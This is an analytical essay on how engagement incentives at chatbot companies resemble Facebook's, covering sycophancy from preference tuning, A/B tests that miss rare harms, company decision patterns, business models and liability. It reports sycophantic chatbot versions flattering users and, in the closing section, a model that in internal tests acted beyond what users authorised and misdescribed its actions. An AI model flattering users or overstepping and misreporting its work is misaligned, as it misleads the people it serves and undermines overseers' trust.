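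In the analysis of real conversations, emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. People in that group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI warns that effects on so few people may disappear in averages across the platform, so harm may be hard to see in a company's usual figures.

### How approval enters a model

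Preference tuning can teach a model to flatter because people often rate flattering answers higher, as they did in the experiments on quarrels. The size of the effect depends on how much weight the ratings get. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, the reward from users' clicks weakened the main reward, which OpenAI said "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted by Bo and colleagues).

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' clicks give the honest answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. If the company adds the click score with weight w, the totals are

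honest: 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when w is below about 0.57. At w = 0.5 the honest answer scores 1.10 and the flattering one 1.05, while at w = 0.6 they score 1.12 and 1.14. Above about 0.57, training pushes the model towards flattery, although the main reward is still higher for the honest answer by the same margin.

User approval can also influence a chatbot after training, when a company chooses which version to release. Suppose it has four candidates and tests how each changes the share of users who return within a week. The effects below, in percentage points, are invented.

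| Version | Effect of better answers | Effect of flattery | Measured change in returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| C | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| D | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The company sees only the last column and releases B, although A gives better answers. The next round of candidates starts from B, so B's flattery becomes the baseline for judging later versions.

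This selection becomes stronger as a company compares more versions. If better answers and flattery affect returns independently and vary by the same amount, the best of five versions will on average be 0.82 standard deviations above the mean on both, and the best of 20 will be 1.32 above. Users get better answers along with the flattery, so the company can't tell from a rise in returns how much of each it has selected. It would need a separate test for sycophancy.

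Selecting among chatbot versions shapes them less than training does, because a test of one candidate against the current model yields little more than a yes or a no, while training can draw on millions of ratings. Companies can strengthen selection by screening candidates before any user sees them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a model that predicts which chatbot versions will raise engagement, trained partly on whether a user returns within six hours. The company uses it to decide which versions enter a live experiment. The paper states that the target "is not user welfare" and that nobody should use the predictions to approve a launch. It also concedes that the screen could discard a version that would have helped users. That version would never reach a live experiment, which might have shown its benefits.

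### Whether people come back

Most of these experiments asked people whether they would use a chatbot again, but people don't always do what they say they will. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) measured whether users returned. Over three weeks, it compared a newly trained chatbot with the version already in use, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned at least once within a week rose by 2.6 points, or about 174 more people. Total minutes of active conversation did not change.

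In the paper's offline results, the training signal was associated with more appreciation and agreement from users, less disagreement and more positive feeling. A more helpful chatbot could produce all four, but so could one that had learned not to contradict people. The researchers did not vary flattery on its own, so the test shows that tuning can bring people back, but not why. It also shows that return visits can rise while time spent stays flat.

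*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another live system in which changes are judged by whether users return and how much they use it. Its main measures are engagement breadth, which is how many users engage each day, and engagement depth, which is how much those users engage. Neither measures whether the conversations helped anyone.

OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, is the closest thing to a live test of flattery itself. But HH differed from the previous version in other ways, so the reported increase in users returning daily can't be attributed to flattery alone.

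OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction in its feedback. At Facebook, longer tests favoured better content, because clickbait eventually annoyed people. The appeal of flattery may not fade in the same way. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's sense of being understood grew faster with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. A company that measured satisfaction after three weeks instead of one might therefore find a stronger case for flattery.

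GPT-5 offers some evidence that a less sycophantic model can keep its users. OpenAI cut the share of sycophantic answers from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*. Some users complained that the model was cold, and evaluators in a Surge AI comparison slightly preferred GPT-4o, which Surge AI described as "a sycophantic friend". OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question", and said it had found no increase in flattery in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. If those tests were sound, OpenAI addressed some of the complaints without making the model more sycophantic.

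ChatGPT kept growing, from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 900 million by February 2026, the figure that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. That rules out a mass departure over GPT-5's style, but the service was also adding features and reaching new countries, and it might have grown faster with a more flattering model. OpenAI could estimate the difference by randomly assigning users to each style for a year and comparing their return rates and well-being.

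## Organizational patterns that recur in AI companies

Experiments can tell a company that flattery brings users back, but managers decide what to do about it. Six patterns seem to link the decisions at Facebook to those at chatbot companies:

- A fast metric outweighs a slow or unmeasured harm.
- The fix has to prove itself, and the product does not.
- Companies weaken fixes more often than they stop them.
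- Warnings in words lose to numbers.
- Companies act after publicity, then return to growth targets.
- The staff who argue for fixes leave.

Some of these patterns hold up much better than others, and two interview studies help to test them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people. Many of the examples in these studies concern fairness between groups of users, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies treat this kind of work than of engagement or chatbots.

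### Why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Facebook's "bad for the world" team weakened its model because people were opening the app less, and OpenAI released HH after a test in which more users came back daily. A standard economic explanation for such choices doesn't assume that anyone is indifferent to harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of teachers, who may teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing if a school pays them by their pupils' test scores.

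In the model, a worker divides her effort between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. Her effort costs her C(t₁ + t₂), so an extra hour costs the same whichever task she spends it on. Her employer sees only a noisy reading of the measured task, x = μ(t₂) + ε, and pays her αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the rate of the bonus. In money terms, the job is worth this to her:

αμ(t₂) + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

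The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the reading. If α is above zero, moving an hour from t₁ to t₂ adds no effort and raises her pay, so she reduces t₁ to zero. If α is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work, so she will divide that amount as her employer asks.

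Suppose a worker willingly works 40 hours, and her work is worth √(t₁t₂) to her employer, where t₁ and t₂ are the hours she spends on each of two tasks. On a fixed wage she can spend 20 hours on each task, which produces 20. A bonus for the measured task might get her to work 50 hours, but she would spend them all on that task and produce nothing of value. When the unmeasured task is essential, as it is here, the best bonus is zero even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. When the tasks compete less for her effort, the competition still lowers the best bonus, but not necessarily to zero.

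This fits what staff say about their incentives. Haugen and Horwitz suspected that bonuses explained one of Zuckerberg's decisions. A trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals such as revenue or monthly users "get in the way" no matter how much people want to do a good job. Early on, someone had advised him to persuade the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main metrics.

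The model assumes that the employer wants both tasks done, but much of the harm from a rumour or a flattering chatbot falls on people outside the company. A company that cares little about them may be getting the behaviour it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Facebook did something like this with its integrity teams, as did OpenAI with its Model Behavior team. But separating the jobs helps only if one worker's success doesn't lower the other's score, and Facebook's integrity staff could not demote a post without lowering the usage figures that their colleagues were trying to raise.

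### What a test can detect

A/B tests add a statistical problem to the problem of incentives, because they detect changes in usage more easily than rare harms. Take an imaginary test with 100,000 users in each group, where possible signs of psychosis or mania start at OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent. A new version raises that rate by a fifth and also raises the share who return the next day from 50 to 51 percent. For two rates p₁ and p₂ and groups of size n, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is

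√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

| | Current version | New version | Gap in standard errors | Users per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 70 | 84 | 1.1 | about 620,000 |
| Return the next day | 50,000 | 51,000 | 4.5 | about 39,000 |

Analysts usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. The rise in returns would easily meet that threshold, but the rise in harm would meet it only about one time in five, even though it is much larger in relative terms.

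OpenAI has enough users to test for changes in rare harms. A group of 620,000 is less than 0.1 percent of its 800 million weekly users. The blogger varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, argues that companies of this size can probably measure effects on vulnerable groups with high precision, and that small relative changes still reach many people. A 5 percent rise in the number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania would affect about 28,000 people, and detecting it would take around nine million people in each test group. That is feasible for OpenAI but not for a small companion app. Any test would also need a reliable way to recognise distress in conversations. If half the people flagged were false alarms, a true rise of 20 percent would look like a rise of 10 percent, and the test would need nearly four times as many users.

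OpenAI did once act on a fast measure of harm. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because more of its content was being flagged, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). Dai, Garcia and colleagues know of no earlier rollback for that reason. This suggests that a harm can compete with usage in a company's decisions once a measure of it changes within days. Of the six patterns, the dominance of the fast metric has the best support, because Facebook's staff recorded their reason in writing and OpenAI has said that positive user signals helped to get HH released.

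### An early signal on Reddit

The harm was perhaps more visible than a short test would suggest. Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, without a preset list, and a language model then labelled them. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both trends turned upward when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

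A trend is easy to see afterwards, so Dai and colleagues also simulated a monitor that had only the posts available at the time. It learns topics from past posts and raises an alert when there is strong evidence that one has grown by more than 5 percent over its historical level. The statistical test keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 10 percent, even with daily checks. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, almost six months before OpenAI released HH.

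That alert was for therapy posts. The rise in attachment posts appears in the retrospective analysis, which nobody could have run in full at the time. Only 364 posts belonged to both topics, out of 2,253 on therapy and 2,926 on attachment. Dai and colleagues also picked the therapy topic by hand, in hindsight. A monitor that used only the topics from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks never raised an alert.

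More therapy posts don't necessarily mean more harm. About 20 percent of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. Reddit users are also younger and more often male than the general public. OpenAI could have learned from the monitor that people had begun to use its product in a new way, which would have been a good reason to look for harm in its own data.

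Dai and colleagues' own timeline complicates their claim that the signal appeared months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o already had a section on emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that testers of the new voice mode had told the chatbot "I'll miss you". OpenAI's study with MIT was under way that autumn. The signal did come before OpenAI published that study in March 2025 and before it changed ChatGPT in response. But OpenAI already knew of the risk, so ignorance can't fully explain why it was not yet searching conversations for distress in April 2025.

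### Who has to prove the case

Facebook's staff had figures on pages that recycled viral posts, but after a meeting with Zuckerberg they set the work aside for projects with "a clearer integrity impact". Interviews by Ali and colleagues describe the same burden of proof elsewhere. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company built around engagement said his team had to link the platform to real-world harm, with evidence strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. He never saw such evidence while he was there.

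Products often face an easier test. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of another large company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director in that part of the company told the same researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because launches went through a review and had their own metrics.

OpenAI engineers chose HH from the candidates with the best scores on tests of intelligence and safety. The company did not require evidence that HH wasn't sycophantic, so testers who thought it was sycophantic had to make that case.

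Some companies now put part of the burden of proof on product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues describe firms where products must pass a review before release, in addition to privacy and security reviews. Product teams document risks and test results, and senior leaders sometimes question whether the data have been cherry-picked. Reviewers can require essential changes before launch and leave others for later. But one interviewee at a company with well-defined release procedures was given three months to work on a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

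Asking for evidence about a fix is reasonable because fixes can also do damage. Removing reshares from Facebook, for example, left people knowing less about the news. But requiring more evidence for a fix than for the product is harder to defend when the product is itself a new version with no more of a track record than the fix, as HH was. The pattern is fairly strong for harms that companies don't test for before release and weaker for harms they do test for.

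### Weakened or stopped

Of the ten Facebook fixes counted earlier, five survived in reduced form and five ended or never started, so these cases don't support the claim that companies mostly weaken fixes. But all three fixes that staff or Jackson linked to engagement or growth were among the five that survived.

A plausible reason is that the loss of usage depends on the strength of a fix, so a team can weaken the fix until the loss disappears, as the "bad for the world" team did. Accusations of political bias are harder to avoid this way, since a partial demotion can attract the same complaint as a full one. Even in that case, Zuckerberg found a compromise on Sparing Sharing.

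Ahlawat and colleagues found similar bargaining among ethics staff, who negotiated which fixes had to come before a launch and which could wait for later releases. Companies sometimes preferred quick "band-aid" measures that kept the schedule. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the engineers' term for the most basic version worth releasing. Problems that resemble a legal risk or a product fault get attention, while other problems rarely do.

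OpenAI's return from HH to GG looks like this sort of compromise, as does Meta's decision to block teenagers from user-created characters but not from its own assistant.

Character.AI is an exception, because it ended open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a weaker one. User protests had saved the model once, but OpenAI announced that it would retire it on 13 February 2026 despite a second protest. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI had little usage left to lose, and retiring an old model also saves the trouble of running it. The evidence gives the pattern some support for fixes that reduce usage and none for other fixes.

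### Warnings without numbers

HH seems the clearest case of a company putting metrics ahead of a warning. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's flattery, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". The team could have measured the flattery. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own.

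Ethics staff in the interviews said colleagues often asked them for numbers. Engineers given a fairness tool wanted to know what score counted as passing, such as 80 or 85 percent, but no such standard existed. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that the case for preventing a harm sounds weak next to a promise to raise the company's main metric by 20 percent by the end of a quarter.

But measuring a problem doesn't always lead a company to act on it. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that the anger reaction was linked to misinformation, and its weight in feed ranking stayed above zero until late 2020. One interviewee, who had managed to get a fairness metric into the company's A/B testing system, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

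Executives can win an argument with a story. Kaplan's worry about a Girl Scout troop selling cookies helped weaken Sparing Sharing, although data scientists had forecast its benefits. OpenAI had a similar argument over when to tell the police about dangerous users. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, says investigators wanted to refer far more cases than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for users' privacy, and the company worried that a young person would be distressed if police came to the family's door.

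OpenAI's leaders decided not to report a user whose descriptions of gun violence had alarmed staff. In February 2026 that user allegedly killed eight people in British Columbia. Altman later apologised, and OpenAI says it would refer the account today. Nothing in Mint's account suggests that usage influenced the decision. Privacy is a serious reason not to report a user, and the case is a warning against assuming that every such refusal is meant to protect engagement.

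Authority seems to matter at least as much as metrics. The pattern is strong in the narrower form that qualitative warnings tend to fail when they come from people who can't stop a launch. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed accepted that their job was to inform product managers rather than decide.

### Publicity and the return to growth

After the Capitol riot, Facebook cut political content and restored some emergency measures, but it ended at least one of those measures again by the end of January. OpenAI withdrew HH within two days of a public outcry, and about six months later Turley declared a Code Orange. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters days before a trial.

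Some staff elsewhere told Ahlawat and colleagues that handling a crisis well was a good way to win resources for their team. But tools built in a hurry for an election or a critical news story often can't be reused. The tendency predates ChatGPT. Ahlawat and colleagues note that *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies chose their projects reactively and haphazardly.

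OpenAI has also acted without a scandal. It began its study with MIT in 2024, before most of the public had heard of sycophancy, and it withdrew the o4-mini update because of an internal figure. Around the release of GPT-5 it added a warning about overuse, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. This is a weaker example because the warning followed months of news stories about delusional users.

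Calling this a return to growth is also an exaggeration. OpenAI had judged HH by return visits before any scandal, so it never dropped the growth target, though the target may have mattered less for a few months in between. The Code Orange also did not undo everything, since OpenAI kept GPT-5, the safer model. There is reasonable evidence that publicity prompts action, but the evidence for a swing back to growth is limited to Facebook's emergency measures and one OpenAI message known from unnamed employees.

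### Staff who leave

Uribe left Facebook frustrated within a year of proposing Sparing Sharing, and Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the day it began testing ads. The interviewed trust and safety worker who talked about quarterly goals had previously left a company where he started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who noticed a serious problem near a launch, and realised he would then have to become a whistleblower without any protection.

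Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, some of them after the interview. One employer had laid off a senior ethics specialist and informally asked an interviewee to do some of the work as a volunteer. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper about social workers in the technology industry, notes that several companies closed or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

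Reorganisations can do similar damage even when no one leaves. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

Departures, though, are the weakest of the six patterns as evidence of a conflict with engagement. People change jobs often in this industry, and if a fifth of a team leaves each year for ordinary reasons, about half of it will be gone after three years. The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 also reached far beyond safety staff. Showing that advocates leave because they lose arguments would require comparing their turnover with that of engineers in the same company, which neither interview study does. There are also examples on the other side. Cox returned to Facebook, and when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented his work on vulnerable users in June 2025, colleagues sought him out to say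 how much it mattered. Departures matter more when nobody takes over the work, as happened when Cox left.

### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

Nearly all the company cases became public because somebody was unhappy. Employees leak documents about proposals that managers refused, and lawyers look for evidence of negligence, but nobody has a reason to tell a reporter about a fix that everyone approved.

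Public accounts could greatly exaggerate how often a company resists fixes. Suppose a company considers 200 fixes in a year, adopts 180 without argument, and weakens or rejects 20. If 30 percent of the disputed fixes become public but only 1 percent of the others do, outsiders will hear of six disputed fixes and about two of the others. They will conclude that the company resists three fixes in four, when it resists one in ten.

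Lawsuits also determine which subjects become public. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports court evidence showing that staff at OpenAI and Microsoft privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Staff may have been just as worried about subjects that nobody has sued over. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an accusation that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety, but this is an unproven claim in a lawsuit.

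Interviews avoid some of this bias because researchers can choose people by their jobs, but many people decline to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of people who enforce platforms' rules, adds that insecure jobs and sudden layoffs also keep these workers from talking to researchers. Those who do speak may be the most frustrated or have the least to lose. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) instead studies cases where responsible AI work won support, which biases its sample toward successes.

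Selection bias mainly undermines claims about how often something happens, such as whether companies usually weaken fixes or wait for a scandal. It has less effect on claims about how a particular decision went wrong. For example, the "bad for the world" team weakened its model to avoid reducing the number of user sessions, regardless of how many other fixes Facebook adopted without trouble.

A complete list of proposals would help settle the question of frequency. Facebook may have one, because the records of its "Eat Your Veggies" review should include the fixes that nobody opposed.

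## Where the comparison with Facebook fails

A chatbot company that makes decisions the way Facebook did could still do a different amount of harm. It earns its money differently, pays for the computing behind every message and supplies the words its users read. Some of these differences should make chatbots less harmful than the 2018 News Feed, but others weaken the checks that eventually exposed Facebook's problems.

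### Who pays

Facebook earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so each extra visit is another chance to show ads. Anthropic, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for each token its models process, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which summarises the prospectus the company published in October before selling shares. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share at roughly 80 percent. Individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription.

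Anthropic has also pledged to carry no advertisements, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that it is not building an advertising network. The pledge probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. An analyst quoted by MediaPost called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", so Anthropic has fewer free users to show advertisements to.

OpenAI is somewhere between the two. In August it described advertising as one pillar of its business, beside consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and an API for developers. Ads were then bringing in $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or about a dollar per user, while a subscriber to the Go plan pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by keeping that user talking.

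That could change. Digiday's *Here's what OpenAI needs to do to reach its billion-dollar ad ambitions* reports that ad buyers have complained since May that they can't spend the money they committed, because ChatGPT has too few places to show ads. OpenAI could create more by showing ads in a larger share of conversations, or by getting people to have more conversations.

dfewer (2026), in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, argues that a service funded by its users earns most by satisfying them just enough to keep them paying, while one funded by ads earns most by shaping its user base to suit advertisers. The first half of this argument is less comforting than it sounds. Keeping people paying is a retention goal, and HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, did well on retention.

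Charging by the token creates its own incentive to pad, since longer answers and extra steps bring in more money. But business customers see the bill and can check whether the software works. OpenAI promoted its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, partly on their ability to produce better results with less text, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Competition for these customers seems to discourage padding.

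Revenue from business customers therefore improves the outcome, most clearly for people who use chatbots at work. It may help others indirectly, because a company that earns most of its revenue from enterprise contracts loses little if people have fewer late-night conversations with its chatbot. It doesn't help users of a companion app that has no enterprise customers.

### What another message costs

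Facebook can show a user one more post for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each answer. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equaled 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). This spending includes the cost of training new models, so it does not show what a single message costs.

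Long conversations are especially expensive because the model has to take account of everything said so far before each reply. Suppose each exchange adds 500 tokens. Over n exchanges, the model reads a total of

500 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. That is 27,500 for ten exchanges and about 2.5 million for 100, so a conversation ten times as long takes more than 90 times as much reading. At the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI charges developers for text sent to GPT-6.2 Sol, the reading would cost about 6 cents for the short conversation and $5 for the long one. OpenAI's own cost is lower, since it can reuse its earlier work on the same text and discounts the price when it does. Still, two such evenings at the full price would use up more than a month's Go subscription.

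Unlike Facebook, a chatbot company that charges a flat fee has a financial reason to discourage very long conversations, which may protect its heaviest users.

The effect is limited, because computing costs did not stop OpenAI from judging HH by whether users came back daily. It is probably weakest for companion apps, which can run on small, cheap models, as Chai did. Advertising could also weaken it. If a message costs one cent (an invented figure), a dollar of ad revenue a year pays for fewer than two messages a week. If OpenAI reached its reported goal of $100 billion a year with two billion users, the $50 a year from each user would pay for about 14 messages a day.

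Subscriptions may not last either. The analyst interviewed by Morningstar expects Anthropic to replace them with charges based on use. Heavy use would then earn the company money instead of losing it, although users would have a financial reason to limit their use.

### One model and no reshares

A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. No algorithm passes it along a chain of friends, and no political party can see that angry answers did well last week and write more of them. The best-documented harm of Facebook's 2018 ranking was how publishers and parties adapted to it, so the absence of that harm is a large point in favour of chatbots.

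A chatbot company can also measure harm in experiments more easily than Facebook could, provided it looks for it. On Facebook, reshares can carry harm from one test group to another. When a chatbot flatters someone, most of the effect falls on that person, who stays in the same group. The experiment would still miss harm to third parties, for example when a flattered user decides not to apologise to his sister.

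On the other hand, mistakes with chatbots spread more widely than Facebook's and are easier to undo. A model's tendencies reach everybody who uses it. The Polish party on Facebook had to learn to write more negative posts, and other parties could choose not to, but HH tended to flatter users in every conversation from the day OpenAI released it. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, whereas Facebook could not make parties forget what they had learned.

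Publishers may still be able to influence chatbots. dfewer cites a long-term study of product searches, which found that search engines struggled against pages written to rank highly. Chatbots that search the web read many of the same pages, and companies that want a recommendation will write for them too. A chatbot that relied heavily on such pages would recreate part of the effect Facebook's ranking had on publishers, though flattery isn't the cause of this problem.

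### Who is responsible for the words

Section 230 protects a platform from liability for harmful material that somebody else wrote. Nobody else writes a chatbot's answers, so the protection probably does not cover them, or covers them less. The New Mexico judge did not restrict infinite scroll but limited what Meta's chatbots may say to minors. This is one trial court's decision, and Meta plans to appeal.

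Courts have also begun to hold social media companies responsible for the design of their products, which narrows the gap. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the next test case there, one of them after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Thousands of similar suits are pending. Such settlements compensate plaintiffs but leave the legal question open, which may lead chatbot companies to prefer them too.

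Responsibility for what a chatbot says should lead to a better outcome, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test for it. Harm may also be easier to prove, since a plaintiff may have a transcript of the chatbot's messages instead of having to reconstruct a feed of thousands of posts by other people. But a family that sues after a suicide will still face the question of whether the chatbot's words caused the death.

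The security expert Schneier goes further in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (April 2026), arguing that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies choose flattery, overconfidence and the use of "I" for profit. He is partly right. Preference tuning teaches a model to flatter because raters like flattering answers, so a company can get a sycophantic model without deciding to build one. But OpenAI cut the share of sycophantic answers by more than half with GPT-5, so a company that knows about the problem and does nothing is choosing to keep it.

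### What outsiders can see

Belli (2026), who in 2017 co-founded the team that became Twitter's group for machine-learning ethics, explains in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* why chatbots are harder to audit from outside than social media. Researchers can study a social media algorithm, at least for public profiles, by recording what it shows. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their chats, which is slow and difficult.

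Outsiders can test some of a chatbot's behavior without the company's help, as Cheng and colleagues did when they measured sycophancy in 11 models. Such tests show how a model responds to a new user, but not how it responds to someone who has confided in it for six months. The worst reported cases developed during long use of this kind. The Reddit posts that Dai and colleagues studied give slightly better evidence about long-term use, but few chatbot users post there.

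A chatbot company can see a great deal; OpenAI, for example, has estimated distress among its users. Much of the harm on Facebook was public, and the company's staff still had to study it before they understood it. With chatbots, staff could learn about a problem early and outsiders much later, if at all. That delay makes the outcome worse, because public pressure preceded many of the changes at Facebook.

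Belli also doubts that voluntary access will last. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ads, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders monitor public posts. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks, through a process Belli worked on. He describes no equivalent for chatbots.

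Private conversations also reveal more than clicks. Facebook might infer that someone owns a dog from the pictures he looks at, but people tell a chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. This strengthens Hitzig's worry about advertising built on such disclosures, since outsiders would struggle to tell whether an ad had exploited one.

### Leaving, and wanting to leave

People join a social network because their friends use it, and they stay because leaving would cut them off. Belli contrasts these network effects with the attachment some people form to a chatbot. ChatGPT answers just as well if none of a user's friends have an account, so switching to Claude or Gemini is easier than leaving Facebook.

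Business customers have even more freedom to leave. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. A company in that position has good reason not to let its product get worse.

But easy switching also makes it riskier to remove something users enjoy. Facebook could give up 50 million hours of viewing a day in 2017 partly because users had no other site with all their friends on it. OpenAI had closer rivals when it declared its Code Orange and code red. It replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought the model back when users protested. When network effects are weak, a company loses users if its product is annoying, and it may also lose them if a safer version feels cold.

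Memory and attachment make switching harder again for some people. A chatbot that has stored months of personal details can give advice that a rival can't match until the user repeats them. Users can't take a companion's character to another service, because it belongs to the company. Weaker network effects probably help people who use a chatbot as a tool and do little for those who treat it as a friend.

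People who treat a chatbot as a friend may also see no reason to stop using it. Facebook's users complained in surveys about the 2018 feed, and its two-year holdout suggests that people drift away from content they resent. Both checks depend on users disliking what harms them. A person may regret an evening spent arguing on Facebook and warn a friend, but someone who thinks a chatbot has finally understood his marriage has no reason to complain and may recommend the chatbot.

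Chatbots may more closely resemble a small, like-minded group whose members confirm one another's beliefs. Belonging to such a group doesn't feel like a vice, so members feel little of the mild shame that discourages people from scrolling for hours. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who mistook a chatbot's endorsement for objectivity fit this description.

This difference probably worsens the outcome most, though some users dislike extra flattery or leave because of it. If most people eventually tire of flattery, long tests would protect them, as they protected Facebook's users from clickbait. Protecting the people who never tire of it would require measuring their well-being directly.

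### Promises in writing

Outsiders had to piece together Facebook's 2018 point system from leaks, but anyone can compare ChatGPT's behaviour with OpenAI's published model specification and advertising principles. This is an improvement even when the documents are vague.

dfewer objects that the advertising principles are in the present tense and commit OpenAI to nothing in future. Choice is also limited, since users on the Go plan can't decline ads. dfewer proposes legal rules in place of promises, including independent audits of the separation between ads and answers, and no ads based on personal profiles unless the user agrees to them.

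Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice president of monetization partnerships, said the company would protect consumer trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports her remarks and compares them with earlier pledges by Facebook and Google. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, and a quiz app later harvested the data of up to 87 million people. Google went public in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil", and judges have since ruled that it illegally monopolised search and advertising technology.

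However, breaking a promise can be expensive. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech, according to Geo News. Meta has said it will appeal. If the judgment stands, a company that secretly breaks a published safety promise takes a serious legal risk. That risk could persuade companies to promise less, and it doesn't prevent a company from openly changing its principles, which dfewer expects OpenAI to do.

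### The release OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was to succeed the company's most advanced one and run in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Internal tests found that it acted beyond what users had authorised and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

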